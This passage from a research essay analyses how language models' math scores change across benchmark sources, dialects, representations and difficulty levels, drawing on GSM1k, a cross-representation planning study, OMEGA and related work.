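| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Command | 44.7% | 38.3% | 6.5 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |

Each drop is more than three standard errors, although luck probably exaggerates them a little because they are the largest of many. The pattern within model families is more convincing. Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models did so to a lesser extent. The 2024 frontier models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude models, did about equally well on both sets. Some Claude models did better on GSM1k, as one would expect if it is slightly easier.

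#### Memorised questions or a familiar style

A drop on GSM1k can have two causes, only one of which is a source effect. The source effect occurs if the model has practised on many problems similar to GSM8K's test questions, such as those in GSM8K's training set, and become better at that style than at others. The model may instead have seen the test questions themselves during training and remembered some answers, which would inflate its GSM8K score without affecting how it handles a new source.

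Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigns to the text of GSM8K's test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper also calls this number a squared correlation, but its other statistics fit an unsquared correlation better.) Memorisation would produce such a correlation, but so would practice on GSM8K's training problems, which makes the style of the test problems more predictable. Comparing the probability of GSM8K's questions with that of GSM1k's would be more informative, because familiarity with the style should raise both, while memorisation should raise only the first.

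The exceptions to the correlation are more useful than the correlation. The Llemma models assigned high probability to GSM8K's text, but their scores barely dropped. Their training data is public and contains very few GSM8K examples, so memorisation can't have affected them much, and the change of writers seems to have had little effect on them either. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL assigned the text relatively low probability, but its score dropped by 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned from its reward model what correct GSM8K solutions look like, even if it never saw the test questions. If so, most of its drop would be a source effect.

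The prompt doesn't seem to be responsible for the drops. It contained five GSM8K examples, which might have favoured GSM8K, but the same model families' scores still dropped when Zhang and colleagues used examples from elsewhere.

Changing only the writers therefore lowers scores by between 0 and about 8 points, and some of the larger drops are probably due to memorisation. By comparison, the model trained by Yadav and colleagues lost 59 points between level 1 and level 5 algebra. But GSM1k is about as close to GSM8K as a new source can be, since people can barely tell them apart, and most pairs of tiers differ far more. We also can't infer much about the strongest models from this result, because their reported GSM8K scores were already above 95% in June 2024, which left little room for a difference to show.

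### The same problem in a different dialect

A larger change of wording can reduce performance much more. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* uses planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. To make a salad, for instance, someone prepares the vegetables (30 minutes) and the dressing (10 minutes), then combines them (5 minutes). The shortest time is 35 minutes, because the dressing can be made while the vegetables are being prepared.

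The researchers tested models on 225 such problems, each written in both standard English and African American Vernacular English. The two versions of each problem have the same steps, times and order constraints, so they require the same calculation.

| Model | Training | Standard English | Dialect | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard English | 69.8% | 50.7% | 19.1 |
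| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Graphs, then standard English | 78.2% | 57.3% | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard English | 69.8% | 57.3% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None on this task | 44.0% | 28.9% | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | None on this task | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 |

The second and last rows make the best comparison. Both models solved 78.2% of the problems in standard English, but the small Qwen model lost 20.9 points in the dialect and GPT-4o lost 5.8. If the dialect versions differed only in being harder, two models with equal scores should lose about the same amount. The 15-point difference between their dialect scores is more than three standard errors, so something other than difficulty must have caused it, presumably GPT-4o's greater familiarity with the dialect. GPT-4o's drop could be due to chance.

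The size of a source effect therefore depends on the model as well as the two sources. The table has no dialect scores for the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether training on standard English made the Qwen models worse at the dialect or they were already worse.

### The same procedure as a graph or a program

The same study also removes ordinary language. The graph version lists which step leads to which, and the task is to find the longest path from start to finish. The code version gives a Python function that finds this path, along with the inputs, and the task is to give the output. The answer to the salad problem is 35 in all three forms.

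The researchers trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models on 1,364 problems in one form and tested them on all three. They used four training methods:

- fine-tuning on final answers alone
- fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model
- fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions
- reinforcement learning with GRPO

Training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with problems stated in words under any method, and sometimes made models worse. This was also true of the larger models tested, up to 8 billion parameters. One model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps in a fishing trip and got 85 minutes. The right answer is 80, because buying a pole and buying bait can happen at the same time. The model had learned to find the longest path in a graph but didn't apply this to the fishing trip, which is the same kind of problem.

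Transfer to harder problems in the same form went much better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 802 simpler problems, measuring complexity as the number of steps plus constraints. Every method except fine-tuning on final answers improved accuracy on more complex problems. The two kinds of change can't be measured in a common unit, so this doesn't show that a new representation is always the greater challenge. Going from three steps to five is a modest increase in difficulty, while rewriting prose as an adjacency list removes nearly all of the original text.

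Poor transfer on a first test also doesn't mean the training was useless. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 78.2% in words after 40 steps of training on graphs and then 40 on words, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on words alone. The graph training must have made the later training more effective. Code had no such benefit, as the model scored 38.2% after 40 steps on code and then 40 on words, below the 53.8% it reached after 40 steps on words alone.

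### Making a question harder by editing it

Researchers can change difficulty while keeping the source the same by editing existing questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) creates variants of GSM8K problems and makes some harder by adding clauses that each require more calculation. The names, style and answer format can stay the same.

Compositional GSM chains two GSM8K questions so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. This design has a useful feature, which is that the expected score is easy to calculate. If a model solves the first question with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, and errors are independent, it should solve the pair with probability

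$$p_1 \times p_2$$

A model that solves 80% of each kind of question should solve 64% of the pairs, because it has to be right twice. Only a score clearly below 64% would suggest that linking the questions adds difficulty of its own. At 95% per question, the expected score is about 90%, so chained pairs leave the strongest models somewhat more room to fail than single questions do.

MATH-Perturb makes simple edits to contest problems, which leave the original solution method working, and hard edits, which make it fail. Suppose a model solves 80% of the original problems, 75% after simple edits and 60% after hard edits. The 5-point drop after simple edits would probably come from memorising the originals, and the further 15-point drop from needing a new method. Without the simple edits, the whole 20-point drop would look like an effect of difficulty. Even the 15-point drop may include some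 memorisation, if the model recognises the original problem and applies a solution that no longer works.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues built pairs of questions in which the hard question is derived from the easy one, so anyone who can solve the hard question should be able to solve the easy one. A model that solves only the hard question either got lucky on it or made a careless mistake on the easy one. Counting these cases gives a rough idea of how much of a score gap is noise.

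### More work, new combinations and new methods

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separately tests three of the things "harder" can mean. It uses about 40 programs, each of which generates one type of mathematics problem, with answers, at a set level of complexity. At level 1, for example, a model has to find the greatest common divisor of numbers with 4 to 7 digits, and at level 5 the numbers have 25 to 30 digits. The wording hardly changes. Because the programs calculate the answers, harder problems shouldn't have more errors in the answer key.

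In the first test, four models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) attempted 100 problems per level. Accuracy started near 100% on the simplest levels and fell towards zero as complexity rose. A score gap of almost 100 points can therefore arise with no change of source or subject. Newer models' accuracy may well collapse only at a higher complexity, since GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4.

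Sun, Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of new problem.

| New problems | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| More complex | Train on logic puzzles at levels 1–2, test at level 3 | Clear gains, smaller than on the trained levels |
| New combination of skills | Train on integer divisors and on polynomial roots, test on common divisors of polynomials | Usually less than 6 points gained |
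| New method | Train on equations solvable by trying fractions, test on one that needs a clever substitution | Often 0% after training |

#### More complex problems

The logic puzzles gave the best result. Training raised accuracy from 30% to 91% at the trained levels, and the model reached 83% at level 3. In geometry, accuracy rose 31 points at the trained levels and 8 at level 3. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained an average of 51 points at the trained levels and 24 at level 3.

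A gain half as large on the harder problems doesn't mean that half of the skill was lost, because the same improvement in odds can produce different gains in accuracy. If training multiplied a model's odds of success by 7.4 at every level, accuracy would rise from 30% to 76% on the easier problems (46 points) but only from 5% to 28% on the harder ones (23 points). Measuring transfer loss at level 3 would require a copy of the model trained on level 3.

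For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 was 3% before training and stayed there whether the model trained on levels 1–2 or 1–4. Neither copy improved on the hard problems, so SGR would be zero divided by zero, and the equal scores don't show that there was no transfer loss. A lack of mixed results in GRPO probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The model attempted each problem 64 times, and even a problem it solves 3% of the time would give both correct and incorrect answers in 86% of cases.

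#### New combinations and new methods

Training produced small gains on problems that combine two skills, but the expected gains were also small. Accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on problems about rotated polygons, from 6% to 16% on counting letter patterns, and from 5% to 20% on problems that combine the two. If the model had to succeed at both skills independently, its expected accuracy on the combined problems would be about 1% before training and 11% after. This estimate is rough because the combined problems don't simply consist of one task of each kind, but the model did no worse than the estimate.

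Training on relevant skills also mattered. When Sun, Hu and colleagues trained the model on common divisors and linear equations instead, accuracy on the same combined problems fell from 5% to 2%. These tests had only 20 to 50 problems, so the 15-point gain is three to eight problems. The researchers also chose this pairing for closer study because it had done well, and most other pairings gained less.

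New methods gave the worst results. The model learned to solve cubic equations by trying fractions as possible roots, for example. This doesn't work for

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

which has no rational roots. The substitution $x = t - 2/t$ turns it into a quadratic equation in $t^5$, but nothing in the training problems suggests this. In one case training even did harm. On problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy rose by 56 points where the usual method worked, and fell from 70% to 40% where a different one was needed.

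The combined and new-method problems have no complexity labels, so they may also be harder than level 3 in the ordinary sense. Their wording also differs from that of the training problems, which reintroduces a small change of source. Either difference, rather than the need for creativity, could explain why training transfers to more complex problems but not to these. A fairer test would compare new-method problems with more complex ones that the untrained model solves equally often.

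### Whether the effects add up

The subtraction argument for measuring domain shift assumes that the effects of difficulty and source are additive. None of these experiments varies both factors fully, but the cross-representation study has data on a closely related case. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics or physics problems, written in words or as Python code, and tested it on all four combinations. The mathematics problems come from levels 4 and 5 of MATH, and the physics problems come from another benchmark, SciBench.

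| Trained on | Maths in words | Maths in code | Physics in words | Physics in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths in words | 40.5% | 48.5% | 15.5% | 46.0% |
| Maths in code | 24.0% | 58.5% | 18.0% | 42.5% |
| Physics in words | 27.5% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 49.0% |
| Physics in code | 31.0% | 41.5% | 28.0% | 59.5% |

Each column compares four differently trained copies on the same questions, so it shows how much accuracy falls when the training data has the wrong subject, the wrong form, or both. On mathematics questions in words, the copy trained on mathematics in words scores 40.5%. Training on physics in words instead lowers accuracy by 13.0 points, and training on mathematics in code lowers it by 16.5. If these losses added up, training on physics in code would lower it by 29.5 points.

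| Tested on | Loss from wrong subject | Loss from wrong form | Sum | Actual loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths in words | 13.0 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 9.5 |
| Maths in code | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Physics in words | 32.0 | 19.5 | 51.5 | 29.5 |
| Physics in code | 17.0 | 10.5 | 27.5 | 13.5 |

In one case, the loss from changing both equals the sum of the separate losses. In the other three, it is 14 to 22 points smaller. If each test had 200 questions, as in the study's other mathematics and physics experiments, these differences have a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so the two largest are unlikely to be noise in the test questions. But each copy was trained only once, and another run might give different results.

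We would expect changing both subject and form to lose less than the sum of the two separate losses, because a change of subject can remove most of the benefit of training and leave little for a change of form to remove. For physics in words, the separate losses sum to 51.5 points, which is more than the best score of 47.5%, so the combined loss could not have equaled their sum. It is less clear why training on physics in code led to a better score on mathematics in words than either single change did.

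Subtraction would give a badly wrong estimate here. On mathematics in words, the total loss is 9.5 points and the loss from the wrong form is 16.5, which leaves −7 points for the wrong subject. That would mean training on physics had helped, but on its own it caused a loss of 13 points. The same error could occur with difficulty and source if both remove the same benefit of training.

That prediction concerns transfer loss, not the score gap. Difficulty and wording can both lower a model's score without any shared benefit running out, at least until its accuracy nears zero. The dialect problems could test this. If accuracy on them falls by the same number of points for simple and complex plans, the effects of difficulty and wording are additive.

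A similar experiment on transfer loss would also take little work. The planning problems already have complexity scores, and roughly 560 of the 1,364 training problems are above the cutoff for simple ones. Researchers could train four copies of a model on 560 problems each, one copy for each combination of difficulty (simple or complex) and format (words or graphs), then test all four on complex problems in words.

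### Whether edited questions resemble naturally hard ones

An edited question helps explain the gap between real tiers only if it is hard for reasons similar to those that make the real hard tier hard. Adding clauses or digits mostly adds work, which can make a question much harder without requiring any new idea. For one type of problem in *OMEGA*, about distributing letters among boxes, a computer solution needs an average of 19 search steps at level 1 and 702 at level 5. A model that solves 98% of the level 1 problems, and has the same small chance of error at every step, would solve just under half at level 5.

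Even there, extra work doesn't fully explain the failures. At the next level, with about 1,284 steps, the same calculation predicts 26% accuracy, but accuracy fell to zero even when models had dozens of attempts. Sun, Hu and colleagues also examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix problems. Calculation made up about 65% of its reasoning on the simplest problems but less than 40% on the most complex, and guesses about the answer took up more of the rest. The calculations it did carry out became more accurate. The model seems to change its approach on long problems, so its failures aren't just accumulated errors.

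Adding steps to GSM8K problems probably imitates natural difficulty fairly well, since *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found that problems with more steps tended to be harder for models. The number of steps hardly mattered for level 5 MATH problems, so lengthening an easy contest problem is unlikely to make it resemble a hard one. Contest problems often depend on seeing which method to use, and OMEGA's new-method problems are closer to them in that respect, although OMEGA has few such problems.

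The good transfer from simple to complex instances may therefore hold between short and long word problems, but not between GSM8K and olympiad problems. Researchers could test whether lengthened problems are hard in the same way as higher-level ones. They could lengthen level 1 MATH problems until a model fails on them as often as on level 5 problems, then train one copy of the model on each set. If the difficulty is the same kind, both copies should do about equally well on new level 5 problems.
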